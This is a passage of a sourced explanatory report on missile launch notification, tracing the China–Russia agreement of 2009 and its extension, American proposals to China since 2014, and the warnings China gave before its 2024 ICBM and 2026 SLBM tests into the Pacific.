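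Other Chinese experts were less enthusiastic. *Missile pact a potential breakthrough*, a China Daily article (Zhang, 2009), quoted Li Bin, an arms control professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as saying that the agreement was "very important" to Russia "but not to China". He thought Russia wanted to spread such agreements around the world to gain bargaining chips in its disarmament talks with the United States. He also thought that China would "pay no price" for signing, and that doing so was "not bad" for relations with Russia.

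Li Daguang's and Li Bin's remarks seem to conflict, since a government that shares a core secret normally gives something up. The terms partly reconcile them. They bar Russia from passing the notices on and let China withhold some of them, so China could share sensitive information without much risk. However, both men were commenting from outside the negotiations, and Li Bin spoke before the terms were published.

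The same article is a source for the contrast Chinese media drew with "offensive" American–Russian agreements. It described the 1971 agreement and the 2000 memorandum, which both deal with launch notices, and then quoted Zhai Dequan of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association as saying that China "won't sign such an offensive agreement". If he meant the memorandum, the objection is odd, because the memorandum limited no weapons and the agreement China signed the next day has the same time limits.

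The 2009 agreement was the first to commit China to telling Russia about its missile launches. Arms Control Today reported that China had never before taken part in bilateral arms control measures with Russia or the United States, but that is true only if one excludes the 1994 agreements.

### Ratification and extension

News reports give several different dates for the agreement and its extension, partly because signing a treaty doesn't necessarily bring it into force. The main dates are:

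- 13 October 2009: the two governments sign the agreement.
- 16 December 2010: it enters into force for ten years, after both houses of the Russian parliament approve it in October.
- 15 December 2020: the defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Sergei Shoigu, sign a protocol by video link to extend it, one day before it is due to expire.
- 26 October 2021: the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, ratifies the protocol.
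- 1 December 2021: the protocol enters into force.
- 16 December 2030: the extended agreement expires.

The protocol entered into force almost a year after the agreement's original expiry date. Did the agreement apply during that time?

Chinese statements give different dates for when the extension took effect. In December 2020 the defence ministry said that it had come into effect on signing, according to the China Daily article *Agreement on missiles extended by 10 years* (Zhang, 2020). The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, also gave 15 December 2020 as the effective date. But in Xinhua's *Extention of China-Russia missile launch notification agreement safeguards global strategic stability* (2021), the foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said that the protocol had "officially entered into force" on 1 December 2021.

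The later date fits the timing of events in Russia. The government did not send the protocol to the Duma until 22 July 2021. On 23 November, after the Duma's vote, Shoigu told Wei that Russia had completed the procedures needed for the protocol to enter into force, TASS reported. Wang announced its entry into force nine days later.

Both Chinese dates would be right if the two governments had applied the protocol provisionally. This common practice in treaty law lets governments start carrying out a treaty on signing, while a parliament is still considering it. Russian officials' wording fits this explanation, because it does not suggest that the agreement had lapsed. According to the State Duma International Affairs Committee's *The International Affairs Committee recommended ratifying the Protocol on the Extension*, Nikolai Pankov, a deputy defence minister, told its members that the protocol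 was meant to "extend the legal regime" of the agreement. The note that accompanied the bill referred to the agreement's "continued implementation".

But neither phrase shows that the protocol applied provisionally, and the committee's account does not mention a clause allowing this. The Chinese defence ministry may have worded things imprecisely in 2020. Provisional application is more likely, since both governments wanted the agreement to continue, but only the text of the protocol could confirm it.

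The answer matters because in the meantime, in July 2021, China tested the glider that flew around the world. If the agreement did not apply provisionally, China had no duty under it to notify Russia of any launch that month. The two militaries could still have exchanged notices out of habit or courtesy.

### What outsiders can tell about compliance

The Russian foreign ministry said in December 2020 that the agreement had "proven to be efficient", according to TASS's *Russia-China deal on notifying of missile launches shows mutual trust, Moscow says*. The Russian defence ministry said the agreement had proved effective, and the Chinese defence ministry said it showed the "uniqueness and high quality" of relations with Russia. The ministries did not say in these statements how many notices the two countries had exchanged, how often either had used its right to withhold one, or whether a notice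 had ever prevented a false alarm.

The terms and most of the dates are well documented, but the claims that China and Russia notify each other of launches and that the system works rely on the two governments' own statements. An outsider who sees a Chinese missile test can't tell whether Russia knew about it beforehand. It is easy to believe that the notices are sent, though, because sending one takes little effort and the militaries have had years to make it routine.

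Alberque and colleagues report no complaints from Russia or China about missing notices, though they do report some from India and Pakistan. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that Russia and China have complied. Indian and Pakistani officials have strong reasons to accuse each other, while Russian and Chinese officials have good reason to keep complaints about a friendly country quiet and raise them at their yearly meeting.

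The extension is somewhat better evidence, because Russia had pressed for the agreement to get warning of Chinese tests and would have had less reason to renew it if the warnings had not come. But renewing took little effort, and by 2020 the two governments had other reasons to do it. In a statement carried by *New Defence Order. Strategy*, the Russian defence ministry said the extension was especially relevant because the United States was deploying missile defences and intended to place intermediate- and shorter-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific region. Launch notices between Russia and China do nothing to counter American missiles, so the two governments might have renewed the agreement as a show of solidarity even if their militaries had found the notices of little use.

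The public record therefore shows that the agreement has lasted, but not that it has succeeded. It would have succeeded if a notice had reassured a radar crew worried by a launch, but neither government has a strong reason to publicize such a case.

### Russian help with early warning

A notice is most useful to a country that can detect the launch, so in the first years of the agreement, Chinese notices were probably more valuable to Russia than Russian notices were to China. Russia had a national early-warning system that could raise a false alarm over a Chinese test. China had several long-range radars but had not yet deployed a comparable system, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

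On 3 October 2019 Putin announced that Russia was helping China create "a missile-attack warning system". His remark did not make clear whether Russia was supplying equipment, software or advice, or whether the two countries would share what their sensors detected. CSIS described the details as unknown, and it remains unclear how much Russia has contributed since.

If the project succeeds, the notices will become more useful to Beijing. Chinese crews will be able to see more Russian tests, and so have more chances to mistake one for an attack. They will also be able to check whether Russia is keeping to the agreement by comparing its notices with the launches they detect.

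## What has the United States proposed, and how has China answered?

The United States has asked China for launch notification since at least 2014. It first sought an arrangement between the two militaries. In 2023 it proposed one for the P5, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). China has accepted none of these proposals, but there is little evidence that it rejected them outright. More often it has left a proposal unanswered or put off the meeting where the two sides would have discussed it.

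### The 2014 memorandum

The American requests grew out of a Chinese initiative. In 2013, according to Alberque and colleagues, Xi Jinping proposed that the two countries negotiate confidence-building measures on major military activities and on encounters between their ships and aircraft. In April 2014 the two defence ministers, Chuck Hagel and Chang Wanquan, proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of major military activities. China was declining official talks on nuclear weapons at the time, as a writer for China-US Focus noted that year. The mechanism therefore gave the United States one of its few opportunities to raise missile launches.

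After ten rounds of talks, the U.S. and Chinese defence ministries signed two non-binding memoranda in the autumn of 2014, one on safe behaviour at sea and in the air and the other on notification. The second, *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014), does not require either country to give notice of any military activity. The two sides declare an "aspiration to establish a voluntary foundation" for notices and leave the details to annexes.

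The memorandum began with two annexes, neither of which deals with missiles. One allows each side to brief the other on its defence policy, for example when it publishes a White Paper, and the briefing may come as late as publication. The other allows each side to invite the other's officers to watch its exercises, and it should send the invitation at least eight weeks ahead. Neither annex commits a country to sending any notices or invitations.

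The two sides can agree to add more annexes. Officers of about colonel's rank are supposed to meet once a year, exchange lists of the notices sent since the last meeting and suggest improvements. That meeting takes place just before the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of defence officials from the two countries. Either side can end the memorandum by writing to the other. Neither may show the other's notices to a third party without written permission.

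The confidentiality rule resembles the one in the 2009 agreement between China and Russia. Otherwise, a launch annex on these terms would have committed China to less than it had already promised Russia, because the annex would have been voluntary and China could have left at any time. The 2009 agreement is binding for ten years at a time. The form of the commitment was therefore probably not the obstacle, though China may have objected to what Washington wanted in each notice.

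### What became of the launch annex

The White House named launch notification as a priority as soon as it announced the memorandum. *President Obama's Visit to China* (2014), a White House fact sheet on Barack Obama's trip to Beijing that November, states that both countries committed to develop the two memoranda further. It then states, without mentioning China, that the United States would "prioritize completing a mechanism for informing the other party of ballistic missile launches". The American priority for the other memorandum was an annex on encounters between aircraft.

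The two governments finished the aircraft annex within ten months. Defence officials signed it on 18 September 2015, together with an annex on notification of military crises, as the Chinese defence ministry confirmed in China Daily's *China, US seal deals on defense* (2015). The crisis annex set out how the two militaries should use a telephone link they had agreed on in 2008. According to its text, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, the annex is an integral part of the notification memorandum. The procedure for adding annexes therefore worked when both governments wanted a result, and they could have added a launch annex in the same way.

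Xi made a state visit to Washington a week later, and each government published a list of outcomes. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two sides committed to keep discussing new annexes on notification, "with the United States prioritizing completion of a mechanism" for missile launches. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) also records an agreement to keep discussing annexes, but follows it with disaster relief, counter-piracy and peacekeeping rather than a mechanism for missile launches.

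The two lists describe the finished annexes in nearly identical words, so the officials who wrote them probably worked from a shared draft. That makes the missing clause look deliberate. The lists are still consistent with each other, because the White House presented the launch annex as an American priority and never said that China had agreed to it. China had agreed to keep discussing annexes in general.

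Mira Rapp-Hooper and Bonnie Glaser wrote CSIS's *In Confidence* before the two governments signed the September annexes. They reported that the United States had pressed for notice of missile launches, while some Chinese officers said privately that China wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither request was acceptable to the other side. This account is the most direct evidence of an early Chinese refusal, though it does not identify who refused or give the wording. If the officers were speaking for their government, the United States also refused a Chinese request.

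No launch annex followed, and the meetings at which the two sides might have negotiated one became less reliable. Alberque and colleagues record that by 2019 China had stopped responding to American requests for briefings on the memorandum about ships and aircraft. In 2020 it refused to meet the United States on arms control, and in August 2022 it cut off all defence meetings. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks did not resume until January 2024, according to a senior American official in the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). These talks, to which the memorandum attached its yearly review, therefore held no session for well over a year.

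### Sullivan's proposal to the P5

By the summer of 2023 the Biden administration was trying a different approach. In a speech on 2 June to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, national security adviser Jake Sullivan called for a formal "missile launch notification regime across the P5", which he described as simple common sense (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, 2023). He called the existing agreements between pairs of these countries "limited and piecemeal". He said a wider agreement would reduce the risk of misreading a launch in a crisis and might lead to other measures, such as crisis channels among the five capitals.

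Sullivan gave no terms, such as which missiles the regime would cover or how much notice a country would have to give. A P5 regime would have been mainly a new commitment for China. Of the ten possible pairs among the five countries, the Hague Code of Conduct already linked six, at least on paper, because the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France all subscribe to it. The 2009 agreement linked China and Russia. The remaining three pairs were China with the United States, with the United Kingdom and with France. China could still have presented the regime as a joint step by the nuclear powers rather than a concession to Washington.

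In the same speech, Sullivan said that China had declined to provide launch notifications. This could mean that Beijing had turned down a request, or only that it sent no notices. His larger complaint was that China would not "compartmentalize" nuclear stability, that is, keep it separate from other disputes. He could point to US dealings with Russia as an example. The day before the speech, Washington had suspended its routine notices to Russia under New START, a treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, because Russia was violating the treaty, but it would still notify Russia of ballistic missile launches.

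The speech was poorly timed, because that same week China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, turned down a meeting with his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, at a conference in Singapore. Asked about China after the speech, Sullivan said that Washington would neither "demand" more openness nor "get down and beg" for talks, and left it to Beijing to decide when it was ready, Breaking Defense reported.

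### The meeting of November 2023

The two governments held arms control talks in Washington on 6 November 2023, their first since 2018. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, met Mallory Stewart, an American assistant secretary of state. Both governments called the talks candid, in-depth and constructive but announced no specific result and no date for another round, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023).

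The official statements did not mention that launch notification had come up. The State Department referred to "practical measures to manage and reduce strategic risks" in the nuclear field and in outer space. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) gives China's list of the topics, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to export controls. One item is "cooperation among five nuclear-weapon states", which might have included Sullivan's idea, but the ministry gave no details.

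American officials described their proposals the following spring. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) lists three: launch notification, a crisis hotline, and steps to avoid dangerous incidents in space. A State Department spokesperson said the notices would cover test launches of "strategic" ballistic missiles, which normally means ICBMs and SLBMs. As described, the notification proposal was narrower than the 2009 agreement, which also requires China to notify Russia of every space launch.

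According to the Chinese ministry, the two sides agreed on 6 November that they should keep up communication. An American official complained to Reuters the next day that the delegation had learned nothing new about China's nuclear forces, but that doesn't mean China refused further talks. On 15 November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that their officials would go on consulting about arms control, among other subjects. Alberque and colleagues write that China declined talks at the 6 November meeting and that Xi reversed the decision when he met Biden, but the official accounts don't support this. The refusal that American officials later described was of the follow-up meeting.

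### Silence, then suspension

In January 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official at the White House, said the Americans were still hoping for an answer to their "more substantive ideas". In a 4 April interview included in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Stewart called launch notification a minimal proposal, similar to what China already had with Russia, and said that Beijing had not taken it up.

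The State Department then complained in public. In *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*, published on 1 May, Hammer (2024) quoted a spokesperson who told the news site Semafor that China "has declined a follow-on meeting and has not provided a substantive response". Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee much the same two weeks later. China had decided against another meeting, but its lack of a substantive response on launch notification could have meant opposition, indecision or a wish to trade the answer for something else.

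Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Hammer that the United States should "stop its megaphone diplomacy" and that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should first make deep cuts. That condition applied to arms control in general and does not explain much about launch notification, which limits no one's weapons. In the reply Hammer reported, Liu did not mention the American proposals.

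China, for its part, wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Stewart said that the United States was willing to discuss this but had many questions, such as how the promise fitted with China's nuclear build-up. Jenkins told the senators that the idea would have to go through the usual consultation among government departments. By that summer, neither government had accepted the other's main proposal. The United States was offering to discuss both at the same meeting, but China was not willing to set a date.

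China's refusal applied to the arms control talks that Stewart and Sun had begun, and Beijing still spoke with Washington in other settings. On 14 May the two countries opened a dialogue in Geneva on the risks of artificial intelligence. At the end of the month Austin spoke with China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, and American officials said nuclear weapons were on the agenda.

On 17 July, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian answered reporters' questions about the American statements by confirming that China was holding off on a new round of arms control consultations (Wang, *Arms control consultations with US halted*, China Daily, 2024). The ministry said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks and that the responsibility lay entirely with the United States (*China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*,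 DW, 2024). Lin said China was ready to keep communicating if Washington respected its "core interests" and created the right conditions.

The sales were real. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four packages that the American government announced after the November meeting:

- $300 million of military electronics and support in December 2023;
- $75 million of similar equipment in February 2024;
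- $300 million of spare parts for F-16 fighters on 5 June;
- $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking, on 18 June.

Together the approved sales came to just over $1 billion, although approval does not always lead to a contract or a delivery. In April, Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan.

The dates only partly fit Lin's explanation. China had already declined the follow-on meeting by 1 May, so the two June packages, about $660 million of the total, cannot have caused that decision. The two earlier packages and the April financing might have. Taiwan had also come up in connection with launch notices years before, when Chinese officers asked for notice of arms sales. So the grievance was old and probably sincere, but Lin's statement may have been partly a public reason for a decision Beijing had made months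 earlier.

Matthew Miller, a State Department spokesman, replied the same day that linking nuclear talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability". He said that the United States remained open to practical steps to reduce risk. Washington believed that rivals should discuss nuclear dangers whatever else divided them, while Beijing treated the talks as conditional on US conduct elsewhere. However, China suspended the whole round of consultations, and the reported statements do not include a judgment on launch notification itself.

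### Two notices and another request

Ten weeks after the suspension, China gave the United States ad hoc notice before firing an ICBM into the Pacific. A Pentagon spokesperson called this "a step in the right direction". The United States then notified China of a Minuteman III test scheduled for 5 November. In the background call of 13 November, a senior White House official told reporters that the two countries had that year, for the first time, notified each other of their ICBM launches.

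The official listed the notices among the gains from a year of restored military contacts. A working group on crisis communications had met in late October, and the two countries' navies and air forces had held safety talks in early November. China had given the warning and kept meeting American officers while its suspension of the arms control talks was still in force. A country could send a notice through military or diplomatic channels without an arms control agreement.

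The Pentagon tried to make the exchange of notices routine. At a conference in Washington later that month, Richard Johnson, a defence official who worked on nuclear policy, welcomed China's notice but said a standing agreement to exchange notices would be better than single warnings (Aliyeva, 2024, *US wants to conclude agreement with China on notification of ICBM launches*). He left the form of the agreement open. He also described the American notice as a one-time response to China's, so the United States was not promising to keep warning China of its own tests in the hope that China would do the same.

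This was an official request, unlike the many suggestions from outside government. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, published a plan for the next administration to draft an agreement and present it to Beijing. The plan did not commit the U.S. government to drafting one, and China had no reason to answer it. Johnson was speaking for the Pentagon, but the administration he served had two months left in office.

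### The second Trump administration

Under Donald Trump, the later US requests were public criticisms more than offers. China told the United States about its July 2026 SLBM test only a few hours ahead. After the test, a State Department official told The Washington Times (2026) that it was "irresponsible" to launch nuclear-capable missiles without belonging to "a regularized mechanism for advanced notification". The phrase could mean a bilateral agreement, a P5 arrangement or the Hague Code.

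The United States and forty other governments addressed their request that August for 24 hours' warning to all countries, and to nuclear-weapon states in particular, according to OODA Loop's *After China's missile test, US and allies demand 24-hour warning next time*. The request did not name China, though Beijing almost certainly understood that it was meant. But unlike the proposal that Stewart's delegation had made to Sun in 2023, this general appeal did not call for an answer from China.

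Chinese and American officials were also meeting quietly that year on the sidelines of international gatherings to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to Xiaodon Liang's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Today, 2026). Liang writes that the last bilateral meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023.

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. Three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the powers of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing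 the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not mention launch notification or commit the parties to limit or reduce weapons. It also does not specify when the dialogue will begin, who will take part or what they will discuss. The promise of three-way talks was new, but the sentence about nuclear war dates back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and all the P5 governments had endorsed it in January 2022.

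Launch notification would fit easily into such talks. The United States had presented it in 2023 as a way to reduce nuclear risk, and Russia already had an agreement with each of the other two countries. Liang also noticed that Xi's published remarks for the meeting did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will join in arms control, the condition Liu had given in 2024.

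Despite the omission, China's position may not have changed. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own. That would have been more than half of the American total, which Kuramitsu put at roughly 3,800 warheads in 2023. Trump's accounts are not always precise, but if he reported the exchange correctly, Beijing was still asking in private for what Xi had left out in public. An earlier presidential promise to hold talks had also failed when China suspended arms control consultations eight months after Biden and Xi agreed to continue them.

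## What warning did China give of its 2024 and 2026 Pacific tests?

China warned the United States and a few other governments before both of its recent Pacific tests. The 2024 warning apparently came less than a day ahead, and the one in July 2026 about two hours ahead. No agreement required either warning, and China's disarmament ambassador has since described giving notice as a gesture of goodwill.

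### The ICBM of September 2024

At 8:44 a.m. Beijing time on 25 September 2024, China launched an ICBM with a dummy warhead on a flight of more than 11,000 km into the South Pacific. China had not fired a missile into the Pacific for 44 years, according to RNZ's *China launch of missile to the South Pacific 'concerning'* (2024). The defence ministry nevertheless called the test a "routine arrangement" in its annual training plan.

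China did not reveal the launch site. Outside analysts placed it on Hainan, the island province in the far south, and thought the missile was a DF-31. It landed in the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone, which a regional treaty created in the 1980s. In government papers reported by the Taipei Times (2025), New Zealand diplomats wrote that they knew of no earlier nuclear-capable missile test that had ended in the zone. Australian documents described in the same article show that China alerted the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Australia and New Zealand beforehand, but described its plans only vaguely.

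The Pentagon nevertheless welcomed the warning. Its spokesperson said that the United States had received "some advance notice" and that this was "a good thing" because it helped to prevent misperception (Mothership, *US confirms China gave advance notice of ICBM test fire*, 2024). Japan's government was displeased and said on the day of the launch that it had received no notice (Hotham, *China launches intercontinental missile into Pacific in rare test*, 2024).

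Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in their CSIS analysis *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, list Japan among the countries that got less than 24 hours' notice in 2024. They also write that every country on their list, including the United States, publicly condemned China for how it gave notice. Japan's own statement on the day is better evidence of what notice it got, and the Pentagon's remarks contradict the claim about public condemnation. Aliyeva reported that Richard Johnson, the Pentagon official who later called for a standing agreement, also said China had not notified everyone in the region.

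That autumn, the United States in turn notified China that it planned to launch a Minuteman III, the American land-based ICBM, on 5 November, the day of the presidential election. Test launches of these missiles usually fly from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, roughly in the direction of Asia. Johnson said that Washington had given "very good advance notice", though his reported remarks do not include the number of hours. He described it as a single occasion, and it remains the only launch notice that the United States is known to have sent China.

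### The submarine missile of July 2026

The second test took place on 6 July 2026 at 04:01 UTC, just after noon in Beijing. A nuclear-powered submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile with a dummy warhead about 7,300 km to the east-south-east. Rodgers and colleagues think it flew over part of the Philippines. China had never before fired a submarine-launched ballistic missile into international waters.

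Hsieh Jih-sheng, a senior Taiwanese military intelligence official, told Taiwan's parliament that the submarine had been on the surface off Guangdong province and that the missile was a JL-2, the older of China's two current types (Liang, 2026, *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*). Other analysts could not tell from the photographs whether it was a JL-2 or the newer JL-3. A flight of this length is close to the JL-2's maximum range, whereas a JL-3 can travel more than 10,000 km.

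Accounts of where the missile came down disagree:

- Liang puts the target area between Kiribati and Tuvalu.
- CNA's *Pacific nations fail to agree on statement condemning China missile test* (2026) puts it between Solomon Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu.
- nonproliferation.eu, citing Taiwanese sources, puts it about 300 km east of Tonga.

The location east of Tonga is probably wrong. Those waters are at least 9,000 km from the coast of Guangdong, which does not fit the reported flight distance and would be too far for a JL-2. The first two areas are close together, and both are roughly 7,000 km from the coast.

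China's public navigation warnings indicated two launches. One matched the missile that flew, and the other would have sent a missile over Japan from the Bohai Sea in the north. Liang concludes that China cancelled the second launch, while Rodgers and colleagues also suggest that China may have been keeping two options open for a single test. Anyone relying on the public warnings had reason to expect a missile over Japan, but China did not launch one on that path.

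The earliest warning Japan received seems to have concerned this missing launch. On Sunday 5 July, China's maritime authorities told the Japan Coast Guard about a temporary zone south of Cape Shionomisaki, on Japan's Pacific coast, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Voices Concern over China’s Missile Launch* (2026). A missile fired from the South China Sea towards Tuvalu would have passed far south of that zone.

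The Japanese embassy in Beijing learned the reason for the zone only on Monday. At 11:30 a.m. Japan time, China's defence ministry said it would launch a ballistic missile, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese website that also gives the warning period as 6 to 8 July. The launch came 91 minutes later. TIMEWELL is not a strong source for the exact time, but Jiji Press' *Chinese Submarine Reportedly Fires Missile toward Pacific* (2026) confirms that the ministry told Japan that day of a launch planned for "shortly". Japan asked China to reconsider. China made no public announcement until after the launch, according to AP's *What to know about China's rare ballistic missile test* (2026).

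### How much notice did each government get?

The biggest disagreement about the 2026 notices is over how much warning Australia received. Rodgers and colleagues report that China gave the United States and Japan "mere hours" but Australia about 23 hours. Australian ministers' statements rule out the 23-hour figure. Penny Wong, the foreign minister, said on 6 July that China had informed Australia that same day, through the defence attaché in Beijing and Chinese officials in Canberra (Australian Foreign Minister's *Television interview, ABC 7.30* (2026)). The missile left the water at 2:01 p.m. Canberra time, so a warning given that day could not have come 23 hours earlier.

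Richard Marles, the defence minister, confirmed the next morning that Australia had received only two hours' warning (Australian Defence Minister's *Television Interview, Sunrise* (2026)). The figure of 23 hours may come from a misreading of Wong's first comments, in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Doorstop, Suva, Fiji* (2026). When a reporter asked when the test would take place, Wong replied that the notification was "within the next 24 hours". Wong was giving the period in which China might launch, and the launch came early in that period.

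New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, also said the warning came only hours before the test, according to 1News' *'Deeply concerning': China fires nuclear-capable test missile in South Pacific* (2026). PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that China told governments in the region it would fire a long-range, nuclear-capable missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific.

US officials gave two slightly different figures for the length of China's notice. On 8 July a State Department official said that notice had come "only a few hours before the launch" and lacked detail (AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026)). On 11 August Victoria Nibarger, an American delegate in Geneva, said that the countries China notified had received "only two hours' notice at best" (ChinaTechNews' *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean*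 (2026)). The Japanese and Australian accounts support the second figure.

| Test | Government | Notice before launch | What China told it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | United States | Less than 24 hours | That a test was coming; details not public | Mothership; Rodgers and colleagues |
| 2024 | Australia, New Zealand, France | Less than 24 hours | A vague indication | Taipei Times; Rodgers and colleagues |
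| 2024 | United Kingdom | Some; length not public | A vague indication | Taipei Times |
| 2024 | Japan | None, by its own account | Nothing | Hotham |
| 2026 | United States | Two hours, or "a few" | Too little, by its own account | ChinaTechNews; AsiaOne |
| 2026 | Japan | About 90 minutes; a sea zone the day before | That a ballistic missile launch was the reason for the zone | TIMEWELL; Adnkronos |
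| 2026 | Australia | Two hours | A sea-based missile test into the Pacific within 24 hours | Australian Defence Minister; Australian Foreign Minister |
| 2026 | New Zealand | Hours | A long-range missile with a dummy warhead, into the South Pacific | 1News; PINA |

The table probably understates what some governments knew. Marles said that Australia had some idea of where the missile was going, partly from what China had told it, but he declined to give details publicly (Australian Defence Minister's *Television Interview, Sky News First Edition* (2026)).

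The countries China left out in 2026 are harder to identify. Nibarger said China had failed to warn every country the test might affect, but reports of the speech do not name the countries left out. CNA reported that only "a handful of nations" had received notice. Rodgers and colleagues do not list the Philippines among the recipients, although they think the missile flew over it. Japan in 2024 remains the clearest case of a government saying China had not told it.

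### The argument in Geneva

China rejected the American criticism within days. On 9 July the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had informed the United States and other relevant parties in advance. She called the complaint a "typical double standard" because American submarines launch strategic missiles every year (China Daily's *China rejects US criticism over missile test notification* (2026)).

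Washington then gathered support. On 11 August, at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum of 65 states in Geneva, Nibarger delivered a joint statement for 41 governments. They called on all countries that launch ICBMs, SLBMs or space launch vehicles to give at least 24 hours' notice, and said that a notice should include:

- the general class of the missile or rocket;
- the time window for the launch;
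- the launch area;
- the planned direction.

They also asked for clear notices to airmen and mariners, covering the area where the missile is expected to come down. The statement criticises "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" without naming China.

The 2009 agreement already requires China to give Russia much the same details, with the same minimum of 24 hours' notice. The change for China would have been giving the information to more governments.

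Li Chijiang, China's ambassador for disarmament, replied at the same meeting, and Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) gives a full account in English. Li said that the United States had recruited other countries, some of them outside the conference, for "microphone diplomacy". He said that China had warned the United States and others as a gesture of goodwill, had tested safely, and had no duty under the Hague Code because it had never joined. According to Li, China had carried out only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five recognised nuclear powers, while the United States had carried out the most. He added that Washington had not met its own notification responsibilities.

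Li was right about the Hague Code, which is voluntary even for its members. But the 41 governments did not say in their joint statement that the Code binds China. They mentioned it as one existing arrangement and asked countries to commit to some arrangement of that kind, so a reply that China has no such commitment restates the problem they were raising.

The figure of three ICBM tests is wrong as stated. Wang (2026), in *中方严斥美国炮制“弹道导弹发射通报”涉华共同发言*, gives the same unqualified figure in Chinese, so the English reports did not introduce the error. Liang writes that China fired two missiles towards the Pacific in 1980 and afterwards tested land- and sea-based intercontinental missiles towards targets in western China, often without announcing it. Li was probably counting only the times China fired into the open ocean, in 1980, 2024 and 2026. That makes three only if the two missiles fired in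 1980 count as one test.

Li had a stronger case on American testing. The United States routinely fires land- and submarine-based missiles into the Pacific, and it is not known to have warned China directly of any launch except one Minuteman III in 2024. But China could receive American notices by joining the Hague Code, and the reports of Li's speech give no example of a notice that Washington owed and did not send. The best example on record dates back to the years when the United States withheld its notices under the Code.

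The American side also overstated its case. The State Department official said that China had fallen well short of standards adopted by "all other P5" states. The United States and Russia must give each other 24 hours' notice, but the Hague Code, to which Britain and France belong, sets no deadline. Liang reports that the code's members have privately discussed and recommended 24 hours, so that much notice is a widely favoured practice rather than a rule that all four states follow.

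Two hours' notice can help if it reaches the radar crews. Norway's letter did not reach them in the month before the 1995 launch. In 2026, attachés and embassies in Beijing had to get China's warning to military command posts in several countries before the missile rose. A day's notice would have left time to pass it on, ask questions and work out which of the two possible launches to expect. The three-day warning period was not unusually vague, since notices under both the 1988 and 2009 agreements stay valid for longer.

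Several of the countries nearest the impact area objected more to the test than to the notice China gave. Marles called the warning "less the issue than the actual test itself". Matthew Wale, prime minister of Solomon Islands, wanted no one to test missiles in the region, "China, America, anybody". CNA reported that Pacific leaders could not agree on a joint condemnation of the Chinese test. The Marshall Islands and Palau were the only Pacific island states among the 41. Earlier notice would help radar crews and airlines, but it would not address Wale's objection to testing in the region.

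### A warning by choice

Li described the notices as voluntary, which left China free to decide each time whether to warn, whom to tell, how early and in how much detail. According to nonproliferation.eu, Li held that China's past notices do not oblige it to send more. China still gets diplomatic credit for them. Rodgers and colleagues report that Chinese diplomats cited the 2024 warning as evidence of transparency at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

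China has no standing duty to notify the United States of launches, so an unannounced launch breaks no agreement and might be one that China chose not to mention. The United States also has no agreed terms for judging whether a warning was late or incomplete, and no yearly meeting, like the one between China and Russia, where it could complain.

In September 2026, Liang counted two Chinese long-distance tests towards the Pacific in recent years, and more are likely. Beijing describes the July launch as part of its annual exercises. K. Tristan Tang, a fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told the Associated Press that it looked like "a systematic move, not an isolated event" (ABC News' *China's ballistic missile launch was a message for the US* (2026)).

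## Why does China notify Russia but not the United States?

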